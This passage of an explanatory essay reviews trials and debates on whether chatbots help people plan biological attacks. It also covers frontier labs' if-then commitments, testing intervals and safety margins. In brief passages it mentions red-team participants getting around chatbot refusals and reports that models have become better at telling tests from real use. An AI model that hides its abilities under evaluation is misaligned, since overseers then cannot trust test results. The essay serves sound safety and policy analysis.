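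Showing that a model gives no dangerous help requires a different kind of test. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, researchers should claim that the model is safe only if the data rule out an effect of that size. This is clearly better than relying on "no significant difference", but someone still has to choose the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, which is 0.94 for RAND's study and 1.15 for OpenAI's, and they suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect. RAND's study could not have recorded an improvement that large, because five times the internet teams' average is 17.6 and the scale stops at 9.

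### Did OpenAI correct away a real effect?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, thought OpenAI had made a statistical mistake that hid a real effect. He objected to its use of the *Bonferroni correction*. If someone runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level, about one will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects. To reduce this risk, the correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value has to be below 0.005.

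Marcus argued that correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense when researchers search through many comparisons with no particular hypothesis in mind. But OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been statistically significant.

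Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test, but researchers can treat a result as a single test only if they commit to that test before they see the data. OpenAI reported five measures side by side, and the correction is meant to guard against picking out the one that happens to be significant afterwards. The footnote is therefore a good reason to run another trial with more experts and one test registered in advance, as Marcus asked.

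Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached the level of concern with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually good biologists, they would have raised its numbers on every task.

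Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference comes from only five people. Even if the same five would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

OpenAI largely agreed with Marcus about the limits of significance testing. It wrote that the usual methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a real danger could be much worse in this case because the aim was to build a warning system. It also interpreted its results as a sign that a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests may help experts find information about biological threats. Given those views, its choice of such a strict correction against false alarms is odd.

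### What the scores leave out

Matthew Walsh (2024) reviewed both studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and thought each team had overstated its conclusions. RAND had tested whether chatbots help people write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 helps them find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon.

The criticism applies most clearly to how RAND publicised its study. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said the results suggest that today's models "do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack" by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues had written in the report itself that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

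Neither study included laboratory work, and it isn't obvious whether including it would have made chatbots look more or less helpful. The physical steps may be so hard that better plans make no difference. Or a chatbot may be most useful when an experiment has just gone wrong and someone needs to know why, in which case both studies left out the work it helps with most.

Walsh also objected to OpenAI's marking scheme, which gave people who missed an early step no credit for later steps they got right. The scheme has some logic, since a project that fails at the second step never reaches the third. But GPT-4 could have supplied several correct later steps without raising a person's score. Amodei had said in 2023 that models could fill in some of the steps, and this scheme is poor at detecting that kind of help. Walsh would have liked both teams to compare why answers failed as well as how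 badly.

OpenAI's five tasks involved different agents and different processes, so one of Walsh's complaints, that OpenAI had used a single scenario, seems to be mistaken.

Walsh also raised the problem of who should do this research. People will suspect a company of going easy on its own product. Independent researchers avoid that suspicion, but they usually can't get the versions without safeguards, which show what a model can do. OpenAI's study had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests, while RAND's teams spent part of their time trying to get around chatbots' refusals.

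### Other trials of the same generation

Developers ran several more trials in 2024, some of which fixed weaknesses in the first two. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had pairs of people spend six hours planning an attack, and gave its model the web search and other tools that OpenAI had switched off. Meta found no significant uplift. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI again tested experts and novices, but assigned them to the internet, the ordinary model or a research version that did not refuse. This design can separate the effect of refusals from the effect of participants' training in biology, which the January study could not do.

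Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that Anthropic did not say how many people took part or make clear whether the result was significant.

Together, these trials are better evidence than any one of them. If GPT-4-level models had made people dramatically better at planning attacks on paper, some of the trials would probably have shown it. But the trials were not fully independent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that Gryphon Scientific was involved in RAND's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies. For RAND's study, Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 people who played attackers, and two of the eight judges worked with it. If Gryphon was wrong about what makes a plan dangerous, that could have affected all three studies.

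Developers still sometimes read too much into small trials. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared how much a new model, Beam, and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices. The report says the result was not statistically significant and one participant's score was a large outlier. It then concludes that, given the small sample, neither model offers novices material uplift. But a small sample is a reason not to draw that conclusion, and comparing two models with each other can't show that neither helps, since both might help equally.

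### What the two teams said about later models

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but could not say how far beyond. The next generation of models might be able to do it, or it might be so complicated that language models would never manage it. The team recommended repeating the exercise as models improved.

The average plan written with a chatbot scored 3.7 points short of "satisfactory", but nobody had run the same exercise with an older model, so there was no way to tell how quickly the gap was closing. The result therefore neither supported nor contradicted Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026. Later trials with novices were much larger and used newer models.

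OpenAI was more openly worried about the future. It wrote that, at the current pace of progress, later systems might give malicious people a sizeable advantage. Its participants had found dangerous information online more easily than it expected, which suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise held attackers back. OpenAI thought that if these became easier to get, the same amount of help from a chatbot would matter more, so a given score could mean greater danger. It had designed the study as a "tripwire" that it could run again on future models, and it planned to use data from the first hundred participants to work out how many it would need next time.

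## The argument over present and future models

Unlike the 2023 experiments, the RAND and OpenAI trials compared people who had access to a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Critics had been asking for this comparison for months, mainly because of its implications for open-weight models. Some researchers wanted developers to keep the most capable future models closed, and gave biological weapons as one of their main reasons. In the debate that followed, critics often asked whether anyone had shown that existing chatbots made attacks easier, while those who favoured restrictions were mostly asking what to do about future models.

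### A critique of the evidence

The policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that publishing some models likely to appear soon might do more harm than good. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed up that paper's citations on biological risk.

1a3orn wanted evidence on two points before anyone restricted open models. The first was that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is useless if an encyclopedia explains it too. The second was that lack of this information is what holds attackers back. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If missing knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of a biological weapon, a chatbot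 can remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty.

Both tests are sensible, though the percentage is a little misleading. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so help with one stage becomes more dangerous if the other stages become easier, even if the chatbot stays the same.

Few of the citations passed. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's evidence was the best and called it "more than zero", but nobody outside the company could see the data behind it. Sandbrink had left open whether chatbots teach dangerous subjects better than search engines do. Most of the rest traced back to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group working without chatbots. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, coverage of that exercise in *Science* had already prompted other reports, which helped alert policymakers at the highest levels.

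1a3orn also criticised the later experiment with Llama 2, whose organisers had replied that models make public information quicker to find and easier to understand. 1a3orn suggested that if good web search had not been invented until 2020, a worried biologist could have made the same argument for outlawing search engines. The comparison shows that making information easier to find is too weak a reason for a ban, because every useful reference tool does that. The comparison applies less well to a model that can also suggest why an experiment failed.

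The most serious accusation was about why the research had been funded. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported several of the groups involved, including at least $5 million over the years for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the policy paper's authors worked. 1a3orn offered two explanations: either the funder had wanted to know the answer and paid for experiments that couldn't provide it, or it had wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. A less sinister possibility is that the funder already thought better models would probably help attackers, and paid for rough early tests so that methods would be ready in time. That would explain the missing control groups, but it would not excuse anyone who cited the results as proof.

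### What the replies conceded

Commenters on the essay accepted much of it. One agreed that existing models did not seem very helpful to terrorists and that the published experiments could not show much either way. 1a3orn had described the policy paper as a case for banning powerful open models, but other commenters pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky. Seger and colleagues asked only that developers assess each model and be willing to keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits.

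They say in the same footnote that they make no prediction about the next generation of models. This fits poorly with their abstract, which refers to dangerous models "likely to be developed in the near future". The cautious reading is that they expected such models at some point but did not know which generation would be the first. That position is reasonable as a rule for developers but hard to test as a forecast.

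Another commenter complained that open-source developers kept replying to a claim about current systems that "nobody serious" was making. This was an overstatement, and a third participant replied that one of the researchers behind the Llama 2 experiment had just said, in effect, that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. The participant also thought it very unclear which future systems the safety researchers would ever allow anyone to publish, and suspected that this explained much of the anxiety among supporters of open models. People can more easily accept a restriction on dangerous future models if someone can tell them which models it covers.

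1a3orn had argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The best reply came from a commenter, who pointed out that a model able to help cure cancer would very likely be able to help with weapons too, since the skills overlap. 1a3orn had compared the benefits of a much better future model with the harm of a small past attack. Anyone who counts the benefits of future models has to count their dangers as well, and a contagious disease could kill far more people than the anthrax letters did.

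One supporter of open models called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument in the long run, because AI was becoming useful for almost everything. Paper and electric light are useful to weapons makers too, and nobody bans them. The commenter wanted to know whether AI helps with weapons more than with other work. This shifts the argument from whether there is any uplift to how the uplift compares with the benefits and with improvements in defence.

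### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to assess the risk that open models add. They defined *marginal risk* as how much open models increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible.

The estimated risk of publishing an open-weight model depends on what people could use instead. In a hypothetical case, 2% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet, 3% with a closed chatbot that refuses most dangerous requests, and 6% with an open-weight model. Publishing the open model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points compared with the internet and by 3 compared with the closed chatbot. If people can easily get around the closed chatbot's refusals, so that 5% succeed with it, publication adds only 1 point. Kapoor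 and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that closed models are safe.

Their method has six steps. A researcher first describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk that exists without open models, and then society's current defences. The researcher next presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could be built, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. For biology they chose the Llama 2 experiment, and found that it neither established the existing level of risk nor gave evidence that open models add to it. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

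The method can favour open models or weigh against them, which makes it more useful than one that always recommends release or always recommends secrecy. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because similar tools had existed for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and people had already been hurt.

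The framework deals less well with time. Forecasts of better models come in only at the last step, as assumptions the researcher should state. Kapoor and colleagues wanted research to reduce the uncertainty first, and thought policymakers could consider further measures if it then showed a significant marginal risk. But they wrote that "open release of model weights is irreversible". If the research takes a year, the measures come too late for a model that is already public. They acknowledged that their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

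They had good reasons to be wary of early rules. Open models let outsiders inspect and adapt the technology, and they give smaller companies something to build on. Open developers can't watch what people do with a downloaded model, so they would struggle to follow rules that make them responsible for everything users do. A duty that means some paperwork for a closed company could therefore stop an open release.

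### No immediate risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and other researchers from academia and industry, asked whether the published evidence justified the attention governments were giving to biorisk. They reviewed work on chatbots and biological design tools and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk. A US government commission on biotechnology had reached a similar conclusion about chatbots in January 2024, also limiting its judgement to "at this time".

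For chatbots, their conclusion relied heavily on trials too small to rule out a worrying effect. They noted the small samples but sometimes wrote as though the question were closed. In the caption to their table of four studies, for example, they wrote that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The evidence was also becoming outdated. The trials in the table covered models of about GPT-4's generation. They mentioned elsewhere that OpenAI had found that its newer o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

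Peppin and colleagues' stronger argument was that they knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at the later, physical stages of an attack. They asked researchers to study the whole chain, to pay more attention to models built for biology, and to describe more precisely how AI would lead to physical harm.

They wrote that dismissing the future danger "would be irresponsible". They called biological harm from AI a future risk and wanted better ways to study future models. But they wanted researchers to develop the theory of how chatbots might help attackers before anyone used it to judge more capable models. They headed this conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It is not obvious that the claim is extraordinary, since it is fairly ordinary to expect a much better scientific assistant to help people with a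 scientific task. The claim that this help would lead to a mass-casualty attack is much bigger and needs more support.

### The case for assessing expected models

People who want to judge expected models usually begin with the steady growth in the resources developers put into them. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for an international panel, estimated in January 2025 that the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much as the largest of 2023. This fits Amodei's testimony, in which the figures for the number and speed of chips imply growth of between 2.8 and 10 times a year. Models' general ability also rose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that leading systems could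 answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists, which they could not reliably do three years earlier.

As with Amodei's extrapolation, though, a forecast of computation does not predict uplift. The experts who contributed to the 2025 report disagreed about whether progress in the following months and years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Bengio and colleagues later added that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that test results are a poor guide to real-world usefulness or risk. Design tools may be even harder to forecast because, as Peppin and colleagues noted, biological data is expensive to produce and often proprietary.

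Unpredictability is not a reason to wait, though, because abilities can appear sooner than expected as well as later. Just before the 2025 report came out, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model. Bengio wrote in the report's preface that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. So the first premise holds for general ability over several years, but it does not show when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

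The case for looking ahead also depends on how long it takes to prepare a filter or a law. If preparation takes two years and a test gives six months' warning, waiting for the test to show danger leaves eighteen months without protection.

Rules written early may target the wrong thing. The October 2023 White House order on AI set reporting thresholds by the computation used in training, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin and colleagues objected that smaller models can match larger ones, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by changing the mix of training data. Such a rule might miss a dangerous model while burdening harmless ones. This is a good argument for preparing measures that would be useful under many forecasts, such as testing laboratories and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. DNA checks also make sense if the sceptics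 are right that the physical steps are the real obstacle.

Almost everyone accepts the last premise, that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Seger and colleagues wrote that there is "no 'undo' function", and Kapoor's group agreed. People disagree about what follows from this. If permanence alone were reason enough to withhold a model, it would rule out every open release, including harmless ones. Keeping a model closed has drawbacks too, and a patient who would have benefited from a year of open research does not get that year back. Still, a developer can end a mistaken delay by publishing the model, but cannot reverse a mistaken release. That difference justifies a higher standard of evidence before release, and it becomes more important as models get better.

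Together, these premises support testing models before release and starting work on safeguards early. They do not show that the next model will be dangerous, so people who use them to argue for an immediate ban also need an argument about how likely that is.

### The case for relying on present models

The opposite argument is that a restriction takes something away from researchers and small companies today, so in fairness its proponents should be able to point to a measured effect. Otherwise, almost any technology could be restricted because of what a later version might do. This argument is persuasive for expensive and permanent rules.

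Requiring measurement before precautions is less persuasive as a general principle, because nobody can measure the effect of a model that does not exist. Developers would have to build each new model before anyone could prepare for it, and even then, a trial as small as RAND's or OpenAI's could miss a real effect. A more defensible principle would require stronger evidence for more burdensome precautions. A company could install an inexpensive filter based on a reasonable forecast, but a lasting ban on publishing models would require much more evidence.

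Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that the link between models' test scores and attacks is unproven. The research that Peppin and colleagues asked for would help to examine that link, and trials of physical laboratory work can test parts of it.

Nobody can test the whole chain, however, since that would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. Researchers have to study harmless substitutes for separate stages and then estimate how the stages combine. A critic can always object that the untested part is the one that matters, but at some point good results on several stages should shift the burden of proof. And if nobody knows how scores translate into attacks, sceptics cannot treat a low score as proof of safety either.

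Their remaining complaint is about who makes the forecasts. A company that sells closed models benefits if governments restrict open ones, and Seger and colleagues admitted that companies might use safety "as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". Research groups also have a reason to keep finding a danger if their funding depends on it.

Both sides of the argument have interests at stake. Joelle Pineau of Meta, which publishes the Llama models, co-wrote Kapoor's paper, and Marie Pellat of Mistral AI, which develops open models, co-wrote Peppin's. These ties do not discredit either paper, and similar ties should not discredit the other side's work. When forecasters have a stake in the outcome, it is sensible to ask them for their data and for a prediction that could turn out wrong.

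### What would count against a warning

1a3orn argued that research provides evidence for a conclusion only if it could also have found evidence against it. An experiment in which every participant has a chatbot can't show that chatbots add nothing. Similarly, a forecast that future models will do something can't be proven wrong if it has no date, because there is always another model to come.

Amodei warned that AI might supply all the missing knowledge by July 2026. A fair test would use the most capable model released by the end of that month, with its safeguards switched off. Before seeing any results, independent biologists would list the hard steps and decide how accurate an answer must be. Testers would then make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability. If it still failed on any of the hard steps, what he warned of would not have happened by that date.

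A model could pass that test and still be little help to a novice, so the practical version needs human participants. Suppose the organisers agree beforehand that doubling novices' success rate would be worrying, then compare novices using the model with novices using only the internet. The result counts against the warning if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates lies below 2, and in its favour if the whole interval lies above 2. If the interval includes 2, the trial has not settled the question.

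Amodei spoke of "a substantial risk", so a single failure would not prove him wrong. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of rain is not mistaken if the day stays dry. But a failed forecast should still reduce confidence in the next one. Take an invented forecaster who in 2023 gives a 60% chance that dangerous models arrive by July 2026, a 25% chance that they arrive in the three years after that, and a 15% chance that they come later or never. If a reliable test in July 2026 finds no danger, the first possibility is gone and the other two have to share the whole probability:

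- The chance of danger by July 2029 becomes 25 ÷ (25 + 15), or about 63%.
- The chance that it comes later or never becomes 15 ÷ (25 + 15), or about 38%.

The forecaster began with an 85% chance of danger by 2029 and should now say 63%. Moving the date back is legitimate only if the forecaster also becomes less confident. After several misses, the forecaster should be fairly doubtful.

Sceptics should likewise say what evidence would persuade them. If they think written answers are not enough, they should say whether a trial with laboratory work would be, and how large an effect it would have to find. Otherwise they can respond to each positive result by demanding another, until only an attack would count as evidence. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The Global Terrorism Database records only a few dozen biological attacks in fifty years, so a year without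 one would be unremarkable even if the risk had doubled.

### The costs of acting early and late

The 2025 report called the problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make protection impossible if AI abilities jump suddenly. Bengio and colleagues repeated the idea a year later and added that early action can entrench measures that don't work. Their writing group included people from both sides of the argument over open models, with Seger on one side and Kapoor and Bommasani on the other. In between, an October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described preliminary signs that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but still called the evidence "limited and contested".

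People can agree that evidence is weak and still disagree about what to do, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. A safeguard costs 10 units (these could be billions of dollars) to build and run. If the next model is dangerous, the expected harm is 250 without the safeguard and 40 with it, for a total of 50 including the safeguard's cost. A third choice is to spend 3 on building the safeguard and switch it on only if a test gives a warning.

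| | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Average cost at 1% chance of danger | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | 0 | 250 | 2.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Build now, switch on after a warning | 3 | 90 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 29.1 |
| Switch on now | 10 | 50 | 10.4 | 14 | 22 |

The figure of 90 assumes that the test catches a dangerous model four times in five (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 250 = 90). With these numbers, waiting is best if the chance of danger is below about 2%. Between 2% and 15%, it is best to build the safeguard and keep testing, and above 15% it is best to switch the safeguard on immediately. Choosing among these options requires a believable probability of danger rather than proof, and the experts disagreed most about that probability.

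The answer changes when the measure has larger drawbacks. Suppose that keeping a model closed loses 100 units of value from research and competition, and reduces the harm by the same amount as the safeguard. Keeping it closed is then better than publishing it only if the chance of danger is above about 48%. A supporter of open models and a supporter of restrictions could therefore agree on a 20% chance of danger and still reach opposite conclusions, because they value openness differently. Seger and colleagues suggested a compromise that loses less of this value, in which a developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes it later if nothing worrying happens. This keeps the middle choice available until the model is public, after which the developer can no longer switch on a safeguard.

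If the test catches a dangerous model only half the time, the loss from relying on it rises from 90 to 150, and switching the safeguard on immediately becomes the best choice at about 7% instead of 15%. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. In this calculation, a weak test is a reason to act sooner, provided that the safeguard itself causes little loss, although weak tests are often cited as a reason to wait for better evidence.

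## Rules for when to test, and how much margin to leave

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The rules were a compromise between testing for present danger and testing for future danger. The companies would test the models they had, but design the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, so that the results would also help them judge the next model. All three later revised their rules.

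### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop this approach in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) defines an *if-then commitment* as a promise that if a model has a certain ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky called the ability a *tripwire*. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

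Karnofsky thought if-then commitments could appeal to people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect little to be required beyond the tests. But both groups have to accept the same tests. A sceptic may think that written tests reveal nothing about laboratory work, while a more worried person may think that a model which fails a test could pass it with better prompting. They would then disagree about whether the "if" condition had been met, much as they had disagreed about timing. Karnofsky conceded part of this, writing that it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a model has a tripwire ability.

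The same paper describes a way to study future models. Novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, and some of them can message a human expert, who stands in for a future AI model. If the expert's advice barely helps, a model as good as that expert probably won't help much either, and the warnings become less convincing. If the advice helps a lot, the transcripts show which questions a model would have to answer, and researchers can turn those questions into a cheaper test. Karnofsky knew of some experiments like this in 2024 but could not share the details.

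### Three thresholds for biology

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, eight weeks after Amodei's Senate testimony. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Models at this level may provide dangerous information, but that information is either no more useful than what a search engine finds or too unreliable to add much risk. Anthropic saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3.

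A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", whether by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". Anthropic meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold covers every kind of deliberate misuse, but Anthropic started with tests for biological weapons.

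OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) has four levels of risk and groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Risk is "high" if the model "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" or gives "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat. An introductory university course in biology counts as basic training. Help that makes experts better able to create a known threat is only "medium", and OpenAI allowed itself to release models at that level.

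Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, has separate thresholds for helping amateurs and experts. A model reaches the amateur threshold if it is capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" that could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". The expert threshold covers helping people with doctorates develop "novel biothreats that could result in an incident of high severity". In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of the models of the time. The company hoped to fully implement the framework by early 2025.

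These definitions depend on the words "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly". None of the companies attached a number to them, so two people could apply them honestly and still disagree about the same result.

The companies also left some margin in the baseline. Anthropic measured added risk against resources such as search engines and textbooks, and left out other companies' language models. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, would count existing closed models when judging how much an open one adds. Their method gives a better estimate of what one release changes. But if every company used it, each could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic said it excluded other companies' models to avoid this "race to the bottom".

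Even a precise threshold would need a test that could show whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI illustrated a "low" rating with a hypothetical result in which biologists with doctorates do no better with GPT and a search engine than with a search engine alone. OpenAI's January 2024 trial made nearly the same comparison, but with 25 experts in each group, it could easily have missed a real gain.

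### Effective compute

All three companies used *effective compute* to decide when to test again. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and better training methods get more out of the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new model uses three times as much compute as the last one, and better methods make each unit twice as effective, effective compute has grown sixfold.

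Nobody can measure this number directly. Anthropic planned to infer it from a model's general performance, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. Google DeepMind combined model size, the amount of training data, compute and progress in methods into one measure. It estimated that a sixfold increase in this measure corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Neither measure is specific to biology. A developer could train a model on much more biological data and greatly improve its answers about biology while its general performance hardly changed. The developer would then have little reason to retest based on a measure of general performance.

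### How often to test

The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold increase takes 12 × log *k* ÷ log *g* months. The growth rates in Amodei's testimony imply that *g* is between 5.7 and 20. A rule that requires a new test after every fourfold increase would therefore require one about every 9.6 months at the lower rate and every 5.6 months at the higher rate.

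| | Growth in effective compute that requires a new test | Other reason to test | Stated margin | Months between tests at 5.7× a year | Months between tests at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4× | Every three months | 6× | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No number | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | Every three months of fine-tuning | 6×, or three months of fine-tuning | 12.4 | 7.2 |

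(Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after the main training run.)

More recent estimates fall in the upper part of Amodei's range. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how much training methods improve each year, from just under threefold to about fourfold. Multiplying these figures gives combined growth of 14-fold to 20-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about six months.

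Progress may be faster for developers who are catching up with others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. If the 60× figure is right, a developer behind the leaders could quadruple its effective compute about every four months without adding chips. An interval between tests that suits a leading company could then be too long for one that follows it.

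If a company's models improved smoothly, the three-month rule would determine when it tests, because effective compute takes longer than three months to grow fourfold at any of the leading developers' rates. But companies train models in separate runs, and a single run can increase effective compute sharply. Suppose a company trains a model with 32 times the effective compute of its last one, at a steady pace over 120 days. The partly trained model reaches 4 times the last model's effective compute on day 15 and 16 times on day 60, so Anthropic's rule requires two tests before the run ends.

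This example also shows why Anthropic's margin of 6× is larger than its interval of 4×. The margin is meant to guarantee that a model that passes without a warning is still more than a factor of six below the threshold. If there is no warning on day 15, the threshold must be above 24 times the old total, a level the model reaches on day 90. The next test starts on day 60, so the company has 30 days to run it while training continues. Without the extra margin, training would have to stop during each test.

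Google DeepMind's testing interval and safety margin are both 6×, which leaves no stated allowance for the time a test takes. The company wanted to be confident that a model would set off the early-warning tests before coming within 6× of the threshold, so there may be some extra room in practice. OpenAI gave no numerical margin, but promised to act on risk levels that its models were "forecasted to reach" as well as those they had reached. Unlike a fixed margin, a forecast can account for faster progress, but outsiders would find it much harder to check.

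Nobody could show that a particular test met the 6× margin, although the margin was a sensible design goal. To know that a test flags models at one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, a company needs to know how much effective compute a dangerous model has, and nobody had built one. Anthropic had not published its biological tests either.

### Leaving time to build safeguards

Finding the danger in time is not enough if the safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts. OpenAI wrote that many of them "require adequate lead time to implement". A company that tests a model today and does nothing will not reconsider until the next test, and only then will it start building. It should therefore start now if:

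distance to the threshold < rate of progress × (time between tests + time to install safeguards)

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it scores 80 out of 100 on a test. The newest model scores 52, and scores have been rising by 2 points a month. The company tests every three months and needs nine months to install its safeguards, so the margin it needs is 2 × (3 + 9), or 24 points. The model is 28 points below the threshold, so the company can wait. Three months later, the score is 58, which is only 22 points below the threshold, so the company has to start installing the safeguards. They are ready nine months after that, when the score has reached 76. If the company had waited for one more test, the score would have been 82 by the time they were ready.

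| Change to the example | Margin needed | Score at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 |
| Scores rise by 3 points a month | 36 | 44 |
| The company tests every month | 20 | 60 |
| The safeguard already exists and takes one month to switch on | 8 | 72 |
| The test understates the model's ability by 10 points | 34 | 46 |

In this example, testing three times as often saves 4 points, while building the safeguard ahead of time saves 16. A company that is unsure when a dangerous model will arrive may therefore gain more from preparing early than from testing more often.

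The same rule applies to effective compute. With three months between tests and nine months to install safeguards, the margin must cover a full year of growth, which is between 5.7× and 20× by Amodei's figures. A 6× margin is just enough at the slowest rate but much too small at the fastest.

The companies responded to this by promising to stop. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model set off a test before the security measures for the next level were ready, and to plan its finances so it could afford a pause. Google DeepMind said it would put further development or release on hold, or add more precise tests. If a safeguard was late, the company would then lose time and money, but the public would not be exposed to a dangerous model.

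This makes a small margin more acceptable, but only if the company keeps its promise when a pause is expensive. Karnofsky doubted that voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to follow. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, after consulting governments.

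Larger margins also cause more false alarms. If Anthropic decided after a thorough analysis that a test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update its policy and resume training. That is reasonable, because an early-warning test should sometimes go off when there is no immediate danger. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the alarm was false, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a new test is better or just more convenient for the company.

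### What can break the rule

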